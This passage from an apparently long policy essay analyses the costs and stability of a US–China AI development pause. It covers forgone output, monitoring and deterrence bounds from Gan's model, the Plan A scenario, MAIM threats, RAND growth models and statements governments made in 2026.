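- In a race, Leader would widen its lead. Giving that up costs Leader $3 trillion and is worth $3 trillion to Follower.
- Monitoring costs each state $0.1 trillion.

Leader will accept up to $7.1 trillion of forgone output, and Follower up to $13.1 trillion.

| AI adds to yearly growth | Forgone output, each state | Leader's net gain | Follower's net gain | Result |
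|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $5.5 trillion | +$1.6 trillion | +$7.6 trillion | Both join |
| 3 points | $8.6 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | +$4.5 trillion | Both join if Follower pays Leader |
| 8 points | $28.4 trillion | −$21.3 trillion | −$15.3 trillion | No agreement |
| 28 points | $251 trillion | −$244 trillion | −$238 trillion | No agreement |

Leader refuses to join without payment if AI adds more than about 2.5 percentage points to growth. Between 2.5 and 3.5 points, Follower gains enough from the pause to compensate Leader. In the 3-point row, any payment between $1.5 trillion and $4.5 trillion leaves both better off.

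Above about 3.5 points, the two states together lose from the pause, so no payment between them can make it worthwhile for both. In the 8-point row, other countries would have to pay them about $37 trillion, more than a year's output of either state. A more realistic remedy would be a pause that lowers the risk by at least 0.84 points instead of 0.3. The two states together would then at least break even, and Follower could again compensate Leader. Leaving existing models in use would also help.

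Suppose a pause by one state alone would lower the risk by only 0.1 points, a reduction worth $3.4 trillion. That is less than the forgone output even in the 2-point row, so neither state would pause alone.

A state that broke a mutual pause would lose the other 0.2 points of safety, worth $6.8 trillion. It could recover at most $5.5 trillion of output in the 2-point row, which would not justify cheating on its own, but up to $8.6 trillion in the 3-point row, which would exceed the loss. A secret program would probably recover less because it could not openly sell its services, but it might also bring a military advantage. An agreement in the 3-point row therefore needs monitoring as well as compensation.

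### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement could last. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI models more capable for 36 months but continue safety research.

If the follower cheats, it has two sources of progress:

**Follower's speed = own research + 0.106 × capability gap**

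In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Its research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. It accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn, so a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project and derived the diffusion rate from them, so the 81 percent also depends on those judgments and was not measured.

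The response window is the time the leader has to discover a breakout and act on it before the follower catches up. It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. In Gan's main example, restarting takes no time, so the window is 12 months at the start of the pause.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. They keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can work faster. After two years the window has shrunk to 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

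A mutual pause is safer than a unilateral one mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces that to 29 percent, and a 12-month mutual pause reduces it to 27 percent. If the leader paused alone for longer, the follower would overtake it, but a mutual pause can last 24 months, which reduces the risk to 7 percent. This result assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

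### Deterring a breakout at a price both will pay

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control, which the two would share equally if they raced. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoff is then:

| What the country does | What its rival does | Payoff |
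|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Both countries are better off pausing together than racing, but each would do even better by advancing while the other pauses. If the paused country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development, and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0.

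Monitoring intensity, m, is the average rate at which inspections would uncover a breakout. At 0.05 a month, for example, finding one would take 20 months on average. In a window of w months, the chance of catching a cheater is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops paying when:

**m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w**

This is the deterrence bound. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing. That gives the participation bound:

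**m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056**

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed for deterrence | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

An agreement can satisfy both bounds only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. Changing the terms moves that date:

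| Terms | Shortest workable window | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 6.9 months | Month 14.8 |
| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it lowers the risk under cooperation, from 10 to 6.8 percent in Gan's model. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, a breakout begun after month 31.8 of the 36-month pause has too little time left to succeed.

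At the start of the pause, the monitoring required in this game catches a cheater in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government worried about its security might want much better odds. Catching 90 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the amount the countries are willing to pay for.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins the strategic prize once it overtakes the paused leader. But in the same scenario, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced stage first. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

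More danger does not always make an agreement easier. If the countries believe the risk is 80 percent, as in Gan's scenario, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Adding the missing output

Gan's payoffs have no separate term for forgone output. The only cost of pausing is the 0.2, which Gan assumes is less than the cost of development. A pause therefore saves each country 0.6, which is 40 percent of its gain from cooperating. This assumption would suit a treaty on missiles, which cost money and produce nothing for consumers. But companies build AI because they expect it to earn more than it costs, so a pause would probably cost a country more than it saved.

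Forgone output can be added by subtracting it from the payoff when both countries pause. The gain that pays for monitoring then shrinks, and cheating becomes more tempting. Using Gan's formulas and catch-up times, the results are:

| Forgone output, in Gan's units | Shortest workable window | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 months | Month 11.6 |
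| 0.2 | 10.9 months | Month 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 12.2 months | Never starts |

The agreement fails from the start if forgone output is above about 0.24, or 8 percent of what a country would lose in a catastrophe. If forgone output only canceled the 0.6 saving, the shortest workable window would be about 27 months, and the agreement would fail even if monitoring cost half as much.

Gan does not specify what one unit is worth in dollars, so it is unclear whether 0.24 is a lot. If the 0.6 saving represents three years of American data center spending, or about $2.5 trillion, then the 0.24 limit is about $1 trillion. That is well below the $5.5 trillion that even a one-year delay would cost if AI adds 2 percentage points to growth. But on this scale a catastrophe would cost the United States less than $13 trillion, which is far too low if it killed everyone.

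Valuing each American life at $10 million gives the opposite answer. The 30-point reduction in risk that Gan assumes would be worth about $1 quadrillion, four times the cost of a one-year delay when AI adds 28 points to growth. Realistic savings and monitoring costs would be tiny by comparison. No single scale makes all of Gan's inputs plausible, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The more general results are that compute growth shortens the response window and forgone output makes both bounds harder to meet.

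### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a detailed scenario for a US–China agreement, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

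The 60-month pause is much longer than any period Gan found workable. Extending Gan's equations gives a response window of about 3.5 months after three years, 2 months after four and 1.1 months after five. For the agreement to hold until a breakout no longer had time to succeed, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in Gan's main example.

Plan A also assumes that the two countries will be level by then, because they raise the limit together. If they are level, a breakout matters only if it gives one country a decisive lead. Gan finds that cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it is 18 months, both far short of 60 months.

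But Gan assumes that a secret program can use all of a country's growing computing power, and Plan A would prevent that. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centers that both can inspect. The planners estimate that they could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

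By Gan's equations, a secret program that had only 1.5 percent of the follower's chips and could not add more would take about 33 months to catch up, and that time would not shrink during the pause. This is several times longer than the 6.9 months required in the main example. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A could therefore pass Gan's test for secret breakouts if nearly all chips are counted.

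An open breakout would be harder to handle. A government could expel the inspectors and restart its known data centers with all of its chips. The other side would find out immediately, but late in the pause it would have only weeks to respond. Plan A relies partly on the threat that each country could destroy the other's data centers.

The monitoring itself looks cheap. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. With American data center spending at $840 billion a year, the added cost would be $0.8 billion to $8.4 billion a year.

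Plan A would also keep much of the economic gain. The paused models could do most office work, and *Introducing Plan A* describes double- and even triple-digit annual growth. Every American would receive a dividend, rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

If the growth forecast is right, both countries would be far richer under the agreement than they are today. But under the participation condition, each government compares the agreement with the no-pause path, which in this scenario reaches superintelligence ten years earlier. A government that expected early superintelligence to be safe would give up an enormous amount of output by joining, so Plan A makes economic sense only for a government that thinks the early path is very dangerous.

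Rapid growth could also start a new rivalry. If two economies started out equal and one grew 150 percent a year while the other grew 100 percent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The plan would restrict AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides monitor, which would reduce the gain from joining.

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's computing but barely covers how they would decide what to allow. This makes the participation condition hard to check, because a government cannot estimate the output it would give up without knowing who sets the limit and how quickly it would rise. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that data centers deliberately left open to attack could tempt a country to strike first during a false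 alarm.

### What monitoring gives away

Monitoring can create security risks as well as financial costs. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state must be open enough to prove it is complying, but that this openness can make it less secure. For example, an inspector who checks a missile factory also learns details about it that would be useful to an enemy.

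The same problem could be worse for AI. Inspectors who can tell whether a training run is legal might also learn how a company trains its models, and a map of every large data center could be used as a list of targets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument but counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the game omits both the security cost and forgone output. Adding the security cost would have the same effect as adding forgone output, and the two together would have to stay below the limit of 0.24.

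Leaked methods would hurt the leader more than the follower, because the leader has more to hide. They would also speed up diffusion and so shorten the response window. A monitoring system that confirmed compliance without revealing how the models work would reduce this harm. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers will take one to two years to develop.

Rivals have sometimes accepted such openness. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, and those limits and their successors lasted for decades, until the last, New START, expired in 2026. But reducing missile forces saved both sides money, whereas a pause in AI would require rivals to give up economic output as well as secrecy.

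### Unequal stakes for the United States and China

Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. The gap in total investment is smaller because the Chinese state also funds AI, but American companies and shareholders have staked far more on new frontier models.

China's official growth target for 2025 was about 5 percent. The United States sets no such target, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named 3 percent as a goal. Neither figure shows how much growth the government expects from AI. How each government expects AI to produce growth matters more. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

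If Chan is right, a pause that stopped new training but left existing models in use would interfere less with China's plans than with America's. A limit on running models would interfere more with China's plans, since its strategy depends on using them widely. The two governments might therefore disagree about which kind of restraint costs less.

China may also have a strategic reason to accept. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. By the same argument, the United States would give up a lead, as Leader does in the two-state example.

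In Gan's game, cooperation can last until month 18.9 when the leader and follower have equal shares of strategic control. If the leader would win 60 percent of control in a race and keeps that share under the agreement, cooperation can last only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

Suppose the agreement instead guaranteed each country half of strategic control, while a race would still give the leader 60 percent. Cooperation could then last until about month 17 by Gan's formulas. The leader's gain from cooperating would fall from 1.62 to 1.26, but it would still prefer the agreement to a race. In this game, the leader would lose little by giving up some of its advantage to make the agreement last.

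A commentary from LawAI describes one way to arrange such a tie. The two countries would build a single base model in a joint laboratory and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. They would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because even the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. The split would compensate the follower with computing power instead of cash, but it would require the United States to give up an advantage it now protects with export controls.

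Countries other than the United States and China have less to bargain with. *MAD problem* puts those two countries' share of the world's frontier computing power at 90 percent, so an agreement between them could work without most other governments. Those governments would still lose output if better models arrived later. Plan A would offer them data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules.

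### What governments said in late 2026

The American, Chinese and British governments all said in late 2026 that people should keep control of AI, but none publicly agreed to limit how capable its companies' models could become.

In September, China's foreign ministry rejected American calls to slow down, saying that warnings about rapid development would only disrupt global governance efforts, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would be a poor offer for China, which would give up output without getting the tie that makes Plan A attractive.

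A week later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. Such talks have almost no effect on output, but they could help each side learn how dangerous the other thinks a race would be.

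The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, went further in an interview, saying the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). *MAD problem* reports that Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of "pausing" AI development, as part of a plan that also calls for the West to share its AI equipment with poor countries. In terms of the participation condition, China was asking for compensation for poor countries rather than for itself.

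Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was also unresolved.

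Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This limits how armies use AI but would not slow the training of new models.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a wider agreement, saying that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham read Parliament a letter from the country's AI Security Institute warning that companies now use AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI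 at Center*, 2026). These measures would reduce economic output only slightly unless a failed check could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

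## How the cost limits what a deterrent threat can demand

A state that refuses to join an agreement might still limit its AI development if a rival threatened it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a great power would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, but would threaten to disable the rival's project and take increasingly severe action if the rival continued.

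They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation. But under MAIM, a state acts before its rival succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

### Deterring and compelling

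The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to persuade a rival not to start something, from compellence, which uses a threat to make a rival stop something it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the rival has to change course in public, often by a deadline, while a deterred rival can deny that the threat is why it held back.

Companies are already training frontier models, so a demand that they stop is an attempt to compel rather than deter. Hendrycks and his coauthors propose demanding that nobody ever begin fully autonomous AI research, which is deterrence as long as nobody has begun. They call such research "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

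A developer could cross that line gradually, by handing over one research task at a time. Delaney warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a rival might never have a clear moment to step in. By the time the rival objected, it would have to force the developer to stop work already under way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

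### When the target yields and when it believes the threat

A threat works only if two conditions hold:

**The target yields if: cost of obeying < expected harm from defying**

**The threat is believed if: cost of carrying it out < cost of letting the rival proceed**

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threatened state would give in. They point out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival disable it. Since the attack might never come, or might fail, defying the threat seems the better choice.

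The objection is strong against a demand for a complete halt and weaker against smaller demands. Take Leader and Follower, the two imaginary states that each produce $30 trillion a year. Follower threatens an attack with an even chance of setting Leader's AI back by two years and doing other damage besides. If the cost of a delay is proportional to its length, Leader will give in to demands for a delay of up to:

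**Chance of success × (years lost + other damage ÷ cost of one year's delay)**

If carrying out a threat would delay AI by an expected one year and do no other damage, Leader would accept a pause of at most one year to avoid it, however much AI is worth. If it would also do other damage, Leader would accept a longer pause. The more AI adds to growth, the shorter that extension would be, because each year of delay costs more relative to the other damage.

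For Follower, the main cost of attacking is the risk of war. Stopping Leader for a year keeps it from widening its lead. That was worth $3 trillion to Follower when AI added 2 points to growth, and suppose it rises and falls with the cost of delay. Stopping Leader also lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, worth $3.4 trillion. Follower values each percentage point of risk to its whole population at $34 trillion, which gives the last column:

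| AI adds to yearly growth | Longest delay Leader accepts, with $2 trillion of other damage | The same, with $50 trillion | Risk of annihilation Follower would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5 years | No practical limit | 0.10 points |
| 2 points | 14 months | 5.5 years | 0.19 points |
| 28 points | 12 months | 13 months | 4.1 points |

A high estimate of AI's value makes the threat more credible but also makes Leader less likely to comply. In the bottom row, Follower would accept a 4 percent risk of its own destruction to stop Leader, yet even a war that cost Leader more than a year and a half of output would gain only one extra month of delay. This combination is the most dangerous because Follower is ready to fight and Leader will not give way.

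In the top row, where AI is weak, Leader would concede years of delay, but Follower has little reason to attack. Follower would accept some risk of war almost entirely because of the assumed danger of extinction. Without that danger, it would accept a war risk of only about 0.004 points. Threats are most likely to work in the middle rows, where AI matters enough to fight over and Leader would still accept a delay of a year or two.

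Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can be useful even if the target continues developing AI. A state that expected interference would spend money protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if such protection made AI projects very resistant to lesser forms of interference, only the threat of open attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. They expect deterrence to slow AI progress but find it implausible that deterrence would stop it permanently.

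Delaney gives rough probabilities for the steps, using China as the state that makes the threat. The first is a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent.

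By Delaney's numbers, the chance that threats or attacks slow AI by six months or more is 42 percent, because the second step already includes that delay. Delaney gives this chance as 25 percent, but that is the chance that the United States also gives in. In the other 17 percent, China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, so AI is delayed without a peaceful settlement. These numbers are one analyst's judgments.

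### When a lead in growth becomes permanent

The value of stopping a rival depends heavily on whether its lead would last. In a second RAND report, Sytsma examines when a temporary lead becomes a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that the lead reinforces itself and the country behind therefore cannot restore the balance through its own policies in time to matter.

The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI spreads faster, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies and catches up. If there is enough hardware and a lead in quality does not reinforce itself directly, the gap still grows when:

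**β × ρ > f × g**

β measures how much wider use improves quality, and ρ measures how much better quality widens use. The leads in quality and in use would fade on their own at yearly rates f and g. If those rates are 15 and 22.5 percent, f × g is about 0.034. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, slightly more than f × g, so the gap keeps growing.

When hardware is scarce, a different feedback loop can dominate, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers, uses more AI as a result, and learns from that use. A chip shortage therefore does not necessarily help the follower, since the richer country can buy more hardware first.

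Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition in which the leader began with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The gap closed in about 20 percent of runs. In the rest, it was still growing at the end, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

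These shares depend mostly on whether a lead in AI quality directly speeds up further progress, as it would in an intelligence explosion. It did in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the 4,000 runs, or some 2,500, included an explosion from the start. By that count, about 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so.

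A hundredfold gap also requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader instead grew at 4.7 percent, in line with Moll and Imas's forecast, and the follower at 2 percent, the leader would be 1.7 times as rich after 20 years. A gap of that size would seriously disadvantage the follower but would hardly justify risking nuclear war.

Leads might also fade faster than Sytsma assumes. In Sytsma's simulations, a lead in quality fades by at most 30 percent a year. In Gan's model of a pause, knowledge spreading from the leader closes 10.6 percent of the gap every month, or about 127 percent a year before compounding. At that rate, the two feedbacks in the example would have to be about 0.54 each instead of 0.2. Gan's figure comes from forecasters' judgments, so it doesn't refute Sytsma's, but it shows that the result depends heavily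 on how well a leader can keep its methods secret.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites two other arguments against a permanent lead. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage.

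Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition between countries to a marathon in which each accumulates the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that managed this harm slightly better could reach advanced AI after its rivals and still pull ahead later.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security planners cannot count on any of this. The United States and China may be only months apart, but whichever automated research first could turn those months into an enormous lead. Sytsma's results also support acting early. In runs without an intelligence explosion, strong restrictions that began once the leader was five times as rich prevented a hundredfold gap 93 percent of the time, but in runs with one they did so only 12 percent of the time. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

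A state that fears an intelligence explosion has the most reason to act before it can tell whether one is coming. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and that two rivals could reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to strike in a crisis. A high estimate of AI's value can therefore make a threat believable even if the estimate is wrong.

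### Four demands in order of price

The estimates in earlier sections give a rough price for each thing a threatening state might ask of the United States:

| Demand | Price | What the threat has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below a limit set above present capability | Nothing until models reach it | Deter |
| Delay new models by one year | $5.5 trillion, if AI adds 2 points to growth for ten years | Compel |
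| Ban autonomous AI through 2045 | $69 trillion, for a moderately cautious planner in RAND's model | Deter new systems and compel the withdrawal of some existing ones |
| Halt all new frontier models for good | $90 trillion, if they would have added 10 percent to output | Compel |

The figures come from different models, so the difference between the last two means little. But within any one model, a full halt must cost at least as much as the ban on autonomous systems, because it would block those systems along with everything else.

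Threats against AI projects alone seem able to secure only the first two demands. Suppose an attack had an even chance of success and would cost the United States as much as a ban on autonomous AI. The United States would accept the ban only if the attack also did more than $69 trillion of other damage, which is more than two years of US output. Only a major war would do that much damage, and it would be ruinous for the attacker too.

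Hendrycks and his coauthors would use threats to deter fully autonomous AI research. This limit is narrower than RAND's ban, because AI could still do other jobs without supervision, but its economic cost is especially uncertain. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030, so banning autonomous research would cost very little by then. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automated research is what can make growth explode, so the same ban could give up most of the gain. A government that accepts Davidson and colleagues' view has the strongest motive to pursue autonomous research, and its rivals have the strongest motive to stop it.

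### Which demands a state could promise to obey

A promise to obey has to last through changes of government and years of temptation to break it. A one-year delay gets easier to keep, because each month of compliance leaves less to give up, while a lasting ban gets harder. At the median growth rates in RAND's model, a country that allowed autonomous AI would after one year be about 2.5 percent richer than a country that banned it, and after 20 years 65 percent richer. The officials who signed the ban would bear little of the cost, and their successors would have far more reason to break it.

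A limit above present capability is easy to promise but may be hard to keep, because it costs nothing until capability reaches it. The promise is more believable if both sides agree in advance on the conditions for raising the limit.

A state that gives in may also face further demands. If there is a 50 percent chance after each one-year delay that the rival demands another, the expected total delay is two years, and the expected cost of giving in rises from $5.5 trillion to about $11 trillion. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected cost is about $27 trillion. A target that expects repeated demands may therefore refuse even one that would cost little by itself.

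The best assurance would probably be for the threatening state to accept the same limit. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to settle if China slowed down too. Sharing the cost would also make the threat easier to believe. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce limits on others.

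A forced pause resembles an agreement if it has equal limits, a fixed end date and some way to check compliance. But under threat, each government compares the pause with a possible attack as well as with a race, so it might accept a pause that it would have rejected in an ordinary negotiation.

The United States could also offer assurances to its rivals. Delaney's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how it could convince them that it would not threaten their existence even if it had AI that could easily defeat them. Rivals who believed this would see less danger in letting the United States proceed and have less reason to attack. Such promises are hard to make binding, since nobody could punish the winner for breaking them. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI systems, so that they would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would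 constrain itself that much.

Some analysts at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. A country that could withstand a rival's lead, or an attack on its own data centers, would be harder to threaten into a pause.

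### Whether waiting raises the price

If restraint becomes more expensive every year, a threat that would work today might fail later. Supporters of a moratorium on new AI chips made this argument in February 2026. They said stopping in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. By early 2026, seven technology companies made up 34 percent of the S&P 500's value, and companies with medium or high exposure to AI were worth about $20 trillion. The moratorium's supporters feared that stopping would soon become politically impossible, however great the danger.

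The comparison mixes two measures. The 2023 figure is money that investors had put into startups, and the 2026 figure is the market value of large companies that also sell many other things. Neither measures the output that would be lost by stopping, and a market fall like the one in November 2026 would make stopping look cheaper without changing what AI can do.

A later delay does not necessarily forgo more output. In the example where AI adds 2 points to growth for ten years, a one-year delay at the start costs $5.5 trillion. The same delay after five years would cost about $3.4 trillion, because half the gains would already have arrived. If AI kept adding 2 points indefinitely, waiting five years would raise the cost over the following ten years from $5.5 trillion to $6.7 trillion, but it would still be about 18 percent of a year's output.

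Debt is a better reason to expect the cost of a pause to rise, because the large cloud companies borrowed far more in 2026 than in 2025 and would still owe the money during a pause.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expects the cost to become more visible as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI. Meanwhile, AI developers will gain money and influence that they can use to oppose limits. A pause that left existing models in use would avoid much of this cost, but a moratorium on new chips would avoid less, because wider use of those models would probably require many more chips.

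Barnett's strongest argument is that controlling inference would be much harder than controlling training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Scher and colleagues also expect inference controls to be necessary once a dangerous model exists. If governments could not trust each other's monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and the economy would lose its existing AI services too. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

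Better methods would also require governments to monitor many more owners of chips, because such methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A developer with a hundredth of today's leading computing power could match today's best models after about four years at the slow rate, and after little more than one at the fast rate.

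Barnett rates company influence as reversible, dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and better methods and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to undo. The paper recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, which would cost relatively little and keep a later pause possible.

Opposition to AI can grow along with dependence on it. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could offset public support for further development, and one reader of the moratorium proposal replied that public concern about wages was already growing. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises GDP but lowers wages in the cognitive occupations that employ most American workers. Most workers could then favor a pause just when it would cost the most output. The local bans on new data centers show that opposition can already stop projects, although complaints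 about power and pollution may not lead to support for a national limit on training.

Public support makes it easier for a government to yield, though it does not reduce the output the country would lose. As Delaney notes, the United States could avoid appearing to submit by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

Dependence on existing models also strengthens a threat when the demand is narrow. If hospitals and banks relied on AI, an attack on data centers would do more harm. If AI adds 2 points to growth, raising the other damage in the earlier example from $2 trillion to $10 trillion increases the delay Leader would accept from 14 months to 23. But Follower's hospitals and banks would probably depend on AI too, and Leader could strike back at them.
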